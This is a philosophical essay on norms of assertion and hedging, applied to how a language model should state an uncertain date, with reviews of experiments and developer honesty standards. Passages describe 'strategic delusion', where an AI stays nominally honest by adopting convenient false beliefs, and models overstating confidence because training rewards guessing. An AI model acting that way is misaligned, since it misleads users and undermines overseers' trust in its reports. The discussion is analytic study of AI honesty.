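Dorst and Mandelkern's theory is mainly about the mental state of having something as your best answer, which they distinguish from the act of voicing a guess. If someone threatens to punch you unless you guess the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should say some number, such as 457, even if you have very little idea. The threat gives you a reason to speak but doesn't make 457 your view of the matter.

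In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) links belief to guessing by arguing that thinking something amounts to having it as one's guess about whatever question is under discussion. It follows that a person can rationally think something with arbitrarily low credence. Mandelkern and Dorst add that people may assert what they think in this sense, which gives them a belief norm that even Jill's remark satisfies.

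Their opponents can accept Holguín's account of thinking and still deny that the contestant asserted anything. Mandelkern and Dorst associate this reply with Benton and van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion*, which describes assertion as an act in which speakers commit to a proposition. Guesses, predictions and speculations would then be different acts with weaker norms. A guess might be proper whenever no rival answer is more probable, so "The war started in 1760" could be a good guess without being a proper assertion. Defenders of this view can add that most contestants would rather say "My guess is 1760", which suggests that the unhedged sentence is too strong.

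Mandelkern and Dorst would accept "sayings" as a word for the whole group of speech acts, and they don't object to finer distinctions within it. But they do object to defining assertions as the sayings with strong norms and then presenting it as a discovery that assertion has a strong norm. To make the claim substantive, their opponents need a way to tell assertions from other sayings without mentioning norms. In the game show, the host's demand might provide one, because everyone heard it and knows to take the answer as a guess. But Liam and Jill spoke without such a demand, and their sentences have the same form as ordinary assertions.

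### When a test or a user forces an answer

A language model taking a multiple-choice test that doesn't allow "I don't know" is in much the same position as the contestant. The examiners know the format required an answer, so they have no reason to treat each answer as a claim to knowledge. Neither does a user who writes "Just give me your best guess." On the separate-act view, "1887" would be a guess in both settings, if a model can perform speech acts at all. Mandelkern and Dorst would count it as a weak assertion.

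The difficulty arises when a user asks for the date without asking for a guess, because training may have rewarded the model for answering whether or not it had good grounds. This pressure works like the threat in the jellybean case, except that the user cannot see it. The user sees the same "1887" whether the model's credence is 0.70 or 0.07. *Guesswork* (2026), which defines the accuracy of degrees of belief by the guesses they license, gives an example in which someone should guess "Left" whether they are 51%, 75% or 99% confident that the path home is to the left, so the guess reveals little about their confidence. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that listeners can tell from phrases such as "surely" and "I'd guess" how far an answer rests on confidence and how far on a wish to be informative. A model can therefore warn the user that its answer may not rest on confidence alone by saying "My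 guess is 1887" instead of "1887".

Test designers can also change the reward for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

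*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.6, a wrong answer costs 1.5 points. If the treaty model goes by its sampling agreement of 0.70, it will expect 0.70 − 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.25 points and answer. Going by the 90% it states, it would expect 0.75. But models with its record are right only 55% of the time on such questions, so answering really earns 0.55 − 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.125 points on average, and the model should abstain. The scoring rule removes the incentive to guess below the threshold, but a model that overestimates its chances will still answer too often.

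To express the threshold in Dorst and Mandelkern's terms, we can treat abstention as the answer that rules nothing out, with an expected value of 1. Naming an exact year is then better than abstaining when the credence exceeds 1 ÷ *J*<sup>0.99</sup>. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a *J* of about 1.7, far below the 29.8 at which "1887" became a better answer than "the 1880s". A guesser with *J* = 30 would name a year with a credence as low as 0.035. That policy suits a game show, where a wrong answer does no harm, but would be reckless in an assistant whose users act on its answers. At a *J* of 1.7, "the 1880s" is a better answer than either the exact year or abstaining, but a test that accepts only a year or "I don't know" gives the model no credit for it.

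### Is belief enough for an AI system?

A belief norm for AI would require a system to state only what it believes, which is how Evans and colleagues define honesty. It is difficult to find out what a system believes. Evans and colleagues also worry that a system could satisfy the norm by changing its beliefs. If it gains from saying something false, it can remain honest by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. This could happen without anyone intending it, since training that rewards both honesty and certain false statements also rewards believing those statements. A developer could also cause it deliberately, and perhaps make the false belief appear only when it is useful.

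The other objection concerns negligent falsehoods, statements that AI systems should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. An honest system can make such statements as long as it believes them. If the treaty model believes that the year was 1887, the belief norm permits it to say so without qualification, even though 30 of 100 runs give a different year and its accuracy record is only 55%. Mandelkern and Dorst's weak conception of belief makes this problem worse because it requires so little confidence.

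Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reply that both objections depend on too thin a notion of honesty. They define an honest act as one that gives the other person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation this means following Grice's rules, including the rule against saying things without adequate evidence. They add a rule, Consideration, that forbids saying *p* if you have reason to think listeners who knew your evidence would not rely on *p*, given what they have at stake. Their example is Norma, who has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. She may say so to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but she should hedge when speaking to Bob, who is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. By the same reasoning, a model with access to its record of 55%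 accuracy might answer "1887" in a casual quiz but not for someone drafting a legal document.

Negligent falsehoods break the rule about evidence, Consideration or both, so they count as dishonest on this definition. For strategic delusion, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give the example of Cooper, a detective who wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him temporarily believe the earth is flat, then tells the members that it is. His statement is honest taken alone, but it is part of a deception he planned beforehand. They argue that a system trained to act honestly would never begin such a plan. They add that truthfulness permits some dishonesty. When John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week, she truthfully says that he has been ill for two weeks, but conceals that she went out with him the night before.

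The reply defends honesty by requiring more than belief, which amounts to admitting that a belief-only standard is too weak. It works better against some versions of the objections than others. Cooper chose to deceive himself, whereas a model whose training gradually rewarded a convenient belief may never have had a plan that an honest agent could have refused. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also judge Consideration by what the speaker believes. In their example, a general, Orelia, tells her king that they will win a battle because an oracle said so. If she believes that the king trusts oracles too, she is being honest, however unreliable the oracle is. Evans and colleagues would instead ask what AI systems of the time could have recognised with the information available. The difference matters if a developer knows that the treaty model's record is 55% but has never told the model. The model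 could then answer "1887" without breaking Consideration, and the fault would lie with the developer.

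## Norms that require reasonable belief, and what people demand in experiments

The reasonable-belief norm forbids the careless assertions that the belief norm allows, but still lets the owner of the stolen cat say "I have a cat at home." Its two best-known versions come from a 2006 paper by Igor Douven and from Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*:

- Douven: assert *p* only if *p* is rationally credible to you, meaning that it would be rational for you to believe it.
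- Lackey: assert *p* only if it is reasonable for you to believe *p*, and you assert it at least partly for that reason.

Lackey's extra clause excludes speakers who have good grounds for a claim but assert it for some other reason. Suppose a manager has seen solid evidence that a clerk stole money, but accuses the clerk out of dislike and would have done so even without the evidence. The accusation satisfies Douven's rule but breaks Lackey's.

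Simion's *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility* lists three reasons philosophers give for preferring a norm of reasonable belief to the knowledge norm: it is simpler, it explains the linguistic evidence equally well, and it allows for cases in which people properly assert things they don't know. Douven, for example, agrees with the critics who interpret "How do you know?" as a request only for reasons. Reuter and Brössel's *No Knowledge Required* explains his view that people word the request this way because those with good reasons for a belief usually know it to be true, or think they do.

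Lottery cases are harder for the norm because it seems to permit Elliot's remark about Stanley's ticket, as does the evidence rule that Williamson derived from the truth norm. A defender can reply that odds alone never make it reasonable to believe something outright, but then has to say what good grounds require beyond a high probability.

### Asserting without believing

In Lackey's best-known case, a teacher called Stella believes in creationism because of her religious faith. She recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She therefore tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion, in which a speaker lacks belief in a claim for reasons unrelated to evidence, but asserts it because they know the evidence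 strongly supports it.

Many philosophers agree that Stella does nothing wrong. If they are right, the belief norm is false, and so is the knowledge norm if knowledge requires belief. Her case also shows that a proper assertion may be insincere, if asserting something expresses belief in it.

In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben describes three ways of resisting Lackey's case. One is to say that Stella does believe what she tells the class. Turri tested this with similar stories, which said that the speaker lacked the belief in one set of experiments but not in another. In both sets, participants mostly approved of the assertion but also said that the speaker believed it. Tebben replies that Lackey stipulates the lack of belief, so participants who reject the stipulation are not judging Lackey's case. That is right, but the results still suggest that some readers may approve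 of Stella because they can't help thinking she believes what she says.

Another objection is that Stella speaks for her school, as a copywriter who writes that a toothpaste freshens breath speaks for the manufacturer. Tebben answers with the case of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that his life will be miserable. Bruno knows that the illness causes this belief and that his circumstances are good. Trying to tell his wife the truth, he says that he has a happy future ahead of him. He represents no institution, so he must be speaking for himself. Tebben also rejects the view, held by others, that selfless speakers assert something different from what they seem to. On that view, Stella might be asserting that the evidence favours evolution.

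Tebben accepts selfless assertions but still defends the knowledge norm by arguing that knowledge requires commitment to a claim rather than belief in it. Stella is committed to what she tells the class, so on this view she knows it.

A norm that requires good grounds but not belief is attractive for AI because we could apply it to a language model without settling whether the model believes anything. It would also avoid Evans and colleagues' worry that a system might stay honest by coming to believe convenient falsehoods, since believing something doesn't improve the grounds for it. Lackey's wording would need some adjustment, because "reasonable for you to believe" assumes a speaker who could have the belief. For a model, we would have to ask whether the information available to it makes the claim reasonable.

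### Turri's watch collector and the word "should"

Experimenters have tested whether the public shares philosophers' intuitions about unlucky speakers. In a 2013 study by Turri, which Graham describes, a watch collector named Maria keeps a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she owns a certain Rolex, and the inventory lists it. Only 3% of participants said that Maria should not tell the guest she has the watch when the inventory was right in the story, but over 80% said so when it was wrong. In a later review, *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, Turri concluded from evidence in several fields that knowledge is a central norm of assertion.

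Critics object that "should" is ambiguous, since it can concern what a rule allows or what would achieve someone's aims. Reuter and Brössel draw a comparison with a well-known test for children, in which someone moves an object to a new box while its owner is out of the room. In one sense the owner shouldn't look in the old box, because the object isn't there, but looking there would break no rule. Likewise, people could say Maria shouldn't make her statement because she wants to tell the truth and would fail, without meaning that she would break a rule.

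Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann checked how people understood the question. According to Graham, 180 of their 202 participants said, as Turri's had, that Maria should not say she has the watch. Marsili and Wiegmann then had half of the 180 choose between two explanations. Of that half, 64% said that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth without necessarily breaking a rule, while 35% said that she would also break a rule.

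Reuter and Brössel also objected that Turri's story mentioned that Maria knew her inventory was imperfect, which might suggest that she ought to have checked. They gave 213 people a version in which a database wrongly lists the watch and Maria tells her guest she has it. When the story mentioned that she knew the database was fallible, 18.5% said that she should tell the guest she had the watch, but 76.9% said that she was permitted to. When the story left this out, the figures were 62.5% and 87.8%.

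They also compared false claims made on good grounds with true claims made on bad ones. In one story, Maria says that her watch is in her safe, where she recently saw it, but a burglar has taken it. She was permitted to say this, according to 90.9% of participants. In another, she forgets that she owns the watch and says it isn't in the safe, which is true only because of the burglar. This time 25.6% said she was permitted to say it, 48.8% said she wasn't, and the rest were undecided. A pair of stories about a party guest gave similar results, with 81.0% approving of the false claim made on good grounds and 17.1% approving of the true claim made on bad ones.

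### Kneer's experiments and Turri's reply

Kneer ran four experiments in the United States for *The norm of assertion* (2018). In one, 337 people read about June, who reads the time from a station clock and is about to tell a friend that it is 5.30. In another, 350 people read about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven an American car for years. The claim was false in some versions and true by luck in others, because the clock had stopped but happened to show the right time, or because Jill had replaced her car with another American one.

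| Claim | Speaker knows it | Speaker should say it | Appropriate or permitted to say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, true by luck | 34–38% | 95% | 93% |
| Time, false | 21–24% | 65% | 85% |
| Car, true by luck | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| Car, false | 14% | 65% | 90% |

Most participants therefore approved of claims they thought the speaker didn't know. In a third experiment, 297 people used seven-point scales to rate a woman's claim that there was yoghurt in her fridge. In every version of the story, their average ratings of whether she should say it, or could appropriately say it, were close to their ratings of whether her belief was justified. They rated her knowledge significantly lower, except in the version where she plainly knew.

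The final experiment tested whether belief is enough to make an assertion acceptable. At an airport, Carlos tells a woman that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. In one version he has read this on the departures board, and in the other he has a hunch and comes to believe it. When he had read the board, 93% of participants approved of his saying it. When he had only the hunch, 16% approved, although 85% said that he believed it. This result challenges Mandelkern and Dorst's view that assertion takes little more than a best guess, although they could reply that the standard is high when a traveller needs the right gate.

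In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri argues that Kneer asked about knowledge and assertion in different ways. Participants chose between saying that Bob "really knows" and "merely believes", but answered the question about assertion with yes or no. The contrast with mere belief discourages people from attributing knowledge. Turri gave 201 people a new version of the car story, with the same kind of options for both questions. When Bob's claim was false and the options were plain, 93% said that he should make it and 60% said that he knew it. When they had to choose between "actually should" and "only thinks he should", and between "actually knows" and "only thinks he knows", 22% said that he actually should make the claim and 2% said that he actually knew it.

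The experiment shows that Kneer's comparison exaggerated the gap between knowledge and assertion, but a gap of 33 points remained with the plain options and 20 points with the contrasting ones. Turri's participants also judged what Bob "should" say, which is still ambiguous. The phrase "only thinks he should" may even encourage people to judge Bob by the facts he is missing. Turri doesn't claim that the knowledge norm holds without exception. He compares it to the rule that people should give to charity, which a person doesn't break by giving nothing today. He also accepts that Kneer found some evidence of a difference between what people should say and what they may say.

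### Permission, excuses and social norms

Marsili and Wiegmann tried to remove the ambiguity by asking about the past. Once Maria has spoken, it is too late to advise her on how to achieve her aims, but people can still judge whether she broke a rule. Graham reports that 82% agreed that Maria *should have* told her guest she had the watch, though she didn't have it. Of those asked instead whether she should not have said it, 73% disagreed.

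Defenders of factive norms can still reply that these people were excusing Maria, as participants did with blameless rule-breakers in Turri and Blouw's studies. Marsili and Wiegmann therefore asked the 155 participants who had approved of her remark whether she had broken the rules of conversation inadvertently or hadn't broken any. Of these, 139 (90%) said she hadn't broken any. When a further experiment avoided the phrase "rules of conversation", 76% of participants called the remark permissible. Of those, 74% said she had done the right thing by answering from her evidence, and 26% said she had a responsibility to tell the truth but could be excused. So about 56% of all participants (0.76 × 0.74), still a majority but a much smaller one, clearly held that a false claim could be proper.

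Graham uses these results to argue that knowledge is not the social norm of assertion, since the best evidence for a social norm is what people permit. People may still normally aim to convey knowledge when they assert things, which would explain why so many say that Maria "should not" make a false claim. On this view, an assertion needs only good grounds to be permissible, though the best assertions express knowledge. Turri defended a similar view in 2014 but gave it up after concluding from his work on excuses that people confuse permissible claims with excusable ones.

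The pattern also holds in Germany and Japan. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, tested new versions of the car and airport stories on 1,091 people. When Bob had good reasons but was wrong about Jill's car, 80% of American, 75% of German and 83% of Japanese participants said he should still say she drives an American one. At the airport, between 96% and 99% in each country approved of Carlos's claim when he had read the board. When he had only a hunch, 12% approved in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan. Turri could object that Kneer used yes-or-no questions, and that contrasting options would have lowered approval of Bob's false claim. But the wording can hardly explain the difference between the board and the hunch, because Kneer asked the same question about both.

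Language models seem to make different assumptions about what speakers may say. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) inferred these assumptions from models' responses to a story about Robin, who has engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models treated it as possible for Robin to assert that the skywalk is not safe. A belief norm allows this assertion, but a justification norm forbids it because it goes against her evidence. The models may have been predicting what someone like Robin would say rather than approving of it.

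### When the speaker is a machine

In all the experiments on proper assertion described so far, the speakers were human. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) compared a human speaker with a robot, but asked about lying. He recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, who works at a hotel reception desk and is either an experienced employee or an advanced AI-driven robot able to make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel.

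When the manager was in her office, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was human or a robot. When she had left without Ken's knowledge, so that his statement was true, 75% still said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the human and the robot about equally. In this setting, they judged a robot's honesty mainly by comparing what it said with what it took to be true.

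However, participants read in the story what Ken "thinks" and "knows", so they didn't have to decide whether a robot can think or know anything. Kneer sees relatively little problem in crediting artificial agents with informational states, even for those who would rather not call them beliefs. The experiment also didn't test how good a machine's evidence must be. It could have done so with a robot in Carlos's place, giving it a departures board in one version and only a poor guess in the other.

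Kneer now leads a project on such questions at the University of Graz, with partners in Zurich, Kraków and Bucharest. The project runs from 2025 to 2028, according to the University of Zurich's *Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction*. The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* describes plans to examine whether people's expectations depend on a system's role, its complexity, the stakes and how far people see it as having a mind.

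By August 2026 the project had produced four papers, none of which tested when an AI system's assertion is proper. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary from the European humanities programme that helps fund the project, listed experiments comparing chatbots with human speakers as still in preparation. The closest of the finished papers, by Kneer, Michele Loi and Markus Christen, compares trust in an AI system with trust in a human expert of equal ability, and finds that how well people calibrate their trust varies considerably between domains. In another, participants were more likely to want an AI system to choose the fair option in a moral dilemma, even if that somewhat reduced the overall benefit. People do not always hold machines to human standards, so the results about Maria and Carlos may not carry over to chatbots.

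### What would count as grounds for "1887"

A model's grounds for an answer could be the text it learned from, a source it has retrieved, or the reliability of the process that produced the answer. Whether the reasonable-belief norm permits the model to answer "1887" without a hedge depends on which of these we count as grounds.

Suppose the model's training data included several good histories that date the treaty to 1887. People can reasonably believe a date they learned at school even if they have forgotten the lesson, and we might treat the model the same way. But it can't consult those histories when it answers, and in 30 of 100 runs it names some other year. Lackey's version also requires the answer to rest on the good grounds. If the model says "1887" because it has learned that many treaties of this kind date from the 1880s, its answer doesn't rest on the histories, so they don't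 help it meet this requirement.

The case is much clearer when the model retrieves a source. If it finds 1887 in a reputable catalogue of treaties and answers on that basis, the flat answer is proper even if the catalogue contains a misprint and the year was 1888. The model is then in Maria's position, and most of Reuter and Brössel's participants would presumably permit its answer, although it would violate both the truth and knowledge norms. If the model retrieves the catalogue but ignores it and gives the year it would have given anyway, it satisfies Douven's rule but breaks Lackey's.

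Now suppose the catalogue gives the year as 1889. The model could resemble Stella if it answers "1889" because of the catalogue while its state still favours 1887. Lackey's norm would permit this answer, whereas a belief norm would require the model to answer "1887" despite the evidence. To tell whether the assertion is selfless, we would have to measure the model's state after it reads the catalogue, since reading it may have changed which year the model favours.

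If the model's grounds for an answer are how reliably it answers, a record of 55% on similar questions is too weak to justify an unhedged answer. Its stated confidence of 90% doesn't add to those grounds, because the same model generated it and the record already includes cases where it was that confident. A record of 95% would be much stronger grounds, but anyone who thinks that odds alone can't justify Elliot's remark will ask why a good success rate should justify "1887".

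It also matters whether the speaker must have access to the grounds. If only the developer knows about the 55% record, the model might seem as blameless as Maria would be if she did not know her database was faulty. But if reasonable belief requires a reliable process, the answer is improper whether or not the model has access to the record. The reliability reading suits a developer deciding how a system should answer, because the developer can consult the record and change the system's behaviour.

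Reuter and Brössel suggest that the required grounds may also depend on who is listening. A doctor may need knowledge, or something close to it, because patients usually can't check what they are told, whereas colleagues can question one another's reasons. A user who can't look up the treaty relies on the chatbot in much the same way. Reuter and Brössel didn't test this idea, and they note that Turri found no effect when he varied how much was at stake.

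An experiment in *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure* (2026) found that people expect speakers to signal that a claim is second-hand when their evidence is less direct than the context suggests, but not when it is more direct. If users expect similar disclosure from chatbots, a chatbot that normally searches the web should say when it answers "1887" from memory.

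## A norm for hedged statements

Benton and van Elswyk argue that norms written for flat assertion give the wrong result for hedged statements. Someone who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" does nothing wrong if she really is guessing. Now suppose the treaty model answers "Probably 1887." The knowledge norm, applied to the claim that the states signed in 1887, makes this answer improper because the model lacks the knowledge, even though "probably" shows that the answer isn't a claim to knowledge.

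Defenders of the knowledge norm can avoid this result by treating hedged statements, like guesses, as a different speech act from assertion. The knowledge norm then doesn't apply to "Probably 1887", so we need another rule for it.

The alternative is a broader norm of assertion. McKinnon's requires only that the speaker have supportive reasons suited to the context, so it covers both hedged and flat statements. Benton and van Elswyk object that this leaves it unclear why anyone would hedge, or against what standard. Goldberg proposes that assertion requires knowledge by default, but that context can raise or lower the standard. He suggests that a hedged statement that falls short of the standard could count as an assertion "by courtesy", since the speaker cooperates by disclosing the shortfall. Benton and van Elswyk reply that a speaker who admits to breaking a rule still breaks it.

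### How to recognise a hedge

On Benton and van Elswyk's account, an unqualified sentence signals by default that the speaker knows its content, and a hedge cancels that signal. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk tests for the signal by adding an admission of ignorance. If someone is asked which plant wilted, they can answer "I don't know. But probably the monstera wilted", but the answer sounds contradictory without "probably". Only expressions weaker than "know" can hedge, so "I know that the monstera wilted" is no weaker than "The monstera wilted".

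The same words can also describe the speaker's own mind, and the question they answer shows which job they are doing. In van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, the example is a corgi that splooted, meaning that it lay flat with its legs stretched out:

- "Which dog splooted?" "I think the corgi splooted." The speaker offers the corgi as the answer, and "I think" is a hedge.
- "Which dog do you think splooted?" "I think the corgi splooted." The speaker reports an opinion, and the report is not hedged at all.

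"Probably" works the same way. If the question is "Who left the party?", a listener can dispute "Jane probably left" by saying that only Jack did. If the question is "Who probably left the party?", the listener has to argue that Jane is unlikely to have left.

Speakers can hedge without revealing their own opinion, as in "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted". A chatbot hedges this way when it answers "One catalogue gives 1887". The user learns that the date comes from a catalogue, but not how confident the model is in it.

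### The positional norm

Van Elswyk proposes a single rule for flat and hedged statements, the positional norm: use a declarative sentence to present *p* only if you are in the epistemic position towards *p* that the sentence signals in that context. What the rule requires depends on the wording:

| Statement | What the speaker must satisfy |
|---|---|
| *p* | know *p* |
| *p*, I think | think *p* |
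| I guess that *p* | guess *p* |
| Probably *p* | *p* must be probable for the speaker |
| It is possible that *p* | *p* must be possible for the speaker |

A speaker can break the rule by signalling support for a claim they reject, or by signalling a stronger position than they have, such as by stating a guess without a hedge. Understating their position does not always break it. Someone who knows that the corgi splooted also believes it, so they follow the rule when they say "The corgi splooted, I believe", although they may mislead the listener.

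The first row is the most disputed. Someone who thinks good grounds are enough for a flat assertion could change that row and keep the rest. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, offer a test that counts against this change. They hedge a sentence with whatever state a rival norm requires. "The talk was about population ethics, I reasonably believe" sounds weaker than "The talk was about population ethics". If the bare sentence required only reasonable belief, the two sentences should commit the speaker equally. The test also counts against Mandelkern and Dorst's view that assertion requires only belief, since "I believe" weakens a claim too. It doesn't work against the truth norm, because "It's true that" has no comparable effect.

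This is good evidence that speakers signal knowledge when they make flat statements, but Graham's objection to Benton also applies here. Speakers may not be required to have the knowledge they signal. Most participants held that Maria broke no rule when she relied on her faulty inventory. If they are right, the positional norm is too strict about flat statements. Van Elswyk notes that researchers have studied the norms for hedged statements less carefully.

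### What hedging is for

Van Elswyk asks what benefit explains why people continue to hedge, much as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. The benefit has to reach both speakers and listeners, because listeners would ignore hedges that didn't help them, and speakers would then stop hedging. This counts against McCready's proposal that hedges exist to protect the speaker's reputation, and against the idea that they exist to limit the speaker's responsibility. Hedging can do both, but neither helps the listener. English also has phrases, such as "Don't hold me to this, but…", that protect the speaker without indicating how well placed the speaker is to know.

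Van Elswyk argues that hedges warn listeners of positional risk, the risk of forming an inaccurate view because the speaker is in a weak position to know. Without hedges, a speaker who didn't know something would have to stay silent, depriving listeners of useful information, or state it flatly and falsely signal knowledge, leaving them unable to tell knowledge from guesswork. A hedge lets the speaker share the information and warn listeners about its quality. Hedging need not make speakers less credible. Van Elswyk cites a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues in which participants found mistaken speakers more believable if they had expressed hesitation.

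By this standard, a permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a poor substitute for a hedge. Like "Don't hold me to this", it applies equally to every answer, so it gives the user no reason to check 1887 more carefully than any other date. A model that adds "probably" to everything has the same fault. Van Elswyk's explanation concerns human conversation, where listeners can stop paying attention to useless hedges. A language model may hedge because its training rewarded cautious wording, so we can't assume its hedges carry the same information.

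### The puzzle about "I believe"

Some philosophers who accept the knowledge norm of assertion think that belief has the same norm, so that people should believe only what they know. They often regard belief as a kind of inner assertion. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle argue that this makes the use of "I believe" as a hedge impossible to explain:

1. A speaker who says "The talk was about population ethics, I believe" is committed to believing it.
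2. If belief requires knowledge, the speaker is also committed to knowing it.
3. A flat statement commits the speaker to knowing it too, so adding "I believe" should not weaken the claim.
4. But it does weaken the claim, so belief does not require knowledge.

Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle argue that "I believe" means the same thing in hedges as it does elsewhere. If it had a special meaning in hedges, such as having a fairly high degree of confidence, we should be able to affirm one meaning and deny the other. "I called my friend a taxi. But I didn't call him a taxi" makes sense because "call" is ambiguous. But "The talk was about population ethics, I believe. But I don't believe that" is a contradiction.

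Lauffer, in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, accepts that "I believe" has one meaning but rejects the third step. He argues that belief requires only some kind of knowledge, whereas a flat assertion often requires a particular kind. For example, a doctor who has heard from her assistant that a patient has pancreatic cancer, but has not looked at the charts, may know the diagnosis. The patient is still entitled to expect her to know it from more than her assistant's word. On this view, a speaker who says "I believe" signals that she lacks the kind of knowledge the situation requires. Lauffer is inclined to say something similar about lotteries. Elliot would then know that Stanley's ticket lost, contrary to Williamson, but not in a way that entitles him to say so.

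Lauffer's reply explains how "I believe" can weaken a claim, but it also implies that speakers who believe something without knowing it in any way are wrong even to say "I believe". People often use the phrase in that situation. If the treaty model has beliefs and believes the year was 1887, van Elswyk's norm permits it to say "I believe it was 1887". Lauffer's view forbids this unless a process that is right 55% of the time can give the model some kind of knowledge.

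### The positional norm and the treaty

The flat "1887" breaks the positional norm because it signals knowledge that the model lacks. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out that someone who asks "Who will win the race, do you think?" has in effect hedged the answer in advance. Likewise, if the user asks "When did they sign it, do you think?", the reply "1887" need not signal knowledge.

To say "I think it was 1887", the model must think it was 1887. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right about how little confidence it takes to think something, a credence of 0.70 is more than enough. "My guess is 1887" is safer still, since 1887 is the year the model favours. But in some of the other 30 runs, the model might say "My guess is 1889". If its real guess is the year it favours across all runs, that reply breaks the norm even though it is hedged.

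"I don't know" also complies and is true, but it leaves out a date that has a 55% chance of being right. The model could have shared that date with a hedge.

Van Elswyk's table has no row for percentages, but the question test helps classify them. If the user asks for the year and the model says "I am 90% sure it was 1887", this is a hedged answer about the treaty. By extension, the norm would require the model to be 90% sure. In our example, however, the user has asked how confident the model is, so the figure is a flat statement about the model itself, and the positional norm requires it to *know* that it is 90% sure. If its credence is 0.70, it can't know this, because it isn't true.

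Even "Probably 1887", which seems the easiest reply to defend, is proper only if 1887 is probable, and the norm leaves open what makes it so. The probability is 0.70 by the model's credence and 0.55 by its record. If "probably" means only "more likely than not", the reply is proper by either measure. If users take it to mean at least 60%, the reply is proper by the model's credence but not by its record. Using the model's credence makes the norm belief-relative, and using its record makes the norm world-relative.

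A third option is to judge 1887's probability on the evidence available to the model. When discussing words such as "possibly", van Elswyk assumes that the relevant evidence is at least partly the speaker's. If we treat "probably" the same way, the 55% record counts only once the developer gives it to the model.

### What developers ask for

Developers' documents mix the two standards. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the honesty that Anthropic has asked of its Claude models since January 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public framework for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the framework covers how models express uncertainty.

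| Developer | Wording | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" | Belief-relative |
| Anthropic | "avoids stating falsehoods" | World-relative |
| Anthropic | "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" | Mainly world-relative |
| Anthropic | avoids conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has" | Belief-relative |
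| OpenAI | "calibrated expression of uncertainty" | World-relative, or both |

OpenAI's phrase is world-relative if "calibrated" has its statistical sense. It is also belief-relative if the model must express its own uncertainty. The company makes truthfulness a default that users can override only with explicit instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and says that expressing uncertainty may need different training techniques from other behaviours.

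Anthropic's standard is stricter than the positional norm in some respects. It rules out conveying too little confidence, so a model that hedged a claim it was sure of would violate it. Askell and Carlsmith also condemn deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice". They ask Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant, whereas the positional norm never requires anyone to say anything. Their honesty rules don't apply to what they call performative assertions, which both speaker and listener know don't express the speaker's own view. If a user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that the treaty dates from 1887, Claude can state that date without hedging and not be dishonest.

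The treaty model could not meet both parts of Anthropic's calibration standard through wording alone, because no figure matches both a credence of 0.70 and a record of 55%. Its credence would have to fall to 0.55, perhaps through further training or because the developer had shown it the record.

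## What a probability statement says or expresses

Van Elswyk's norm would permit "It is 90% likely that it was 1887" only if 1887 is 90% likely for the speaker. This likelihood can't be an objective chance, like a coin's chance of landing heads, because the date of the treaty is already settled. Descriptivists think the sentence still states a fact, either about the speaker's credence or about the evidence. Expressivists think it expresses a credence without stating a fact, much as "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that probabilities are part of what people believe, assert and know.

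### A fact about the speaker or about the evidence

On the simplest descriptivist reading, the sentence is a self-report and means that the speaker's credence in 1887 is 0.90. A truth norm then requires the speaker to report that credence accurately, and a knowledge norm requires the speaker to know what it is.

On the other descriptivist reading, the sentence is about how strongly some body of evidence supports 1887. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) calls this evidential probability. In its example, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. After that first toss, the objective probability that the next one lands heads is 0 or 1, and people's credences could be anything. But for someone who knows only the set-up, the evidential probability is ½. A probability statement about the treaty's date could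 likewise be true or false depending on how strongly the evidence supports that date.

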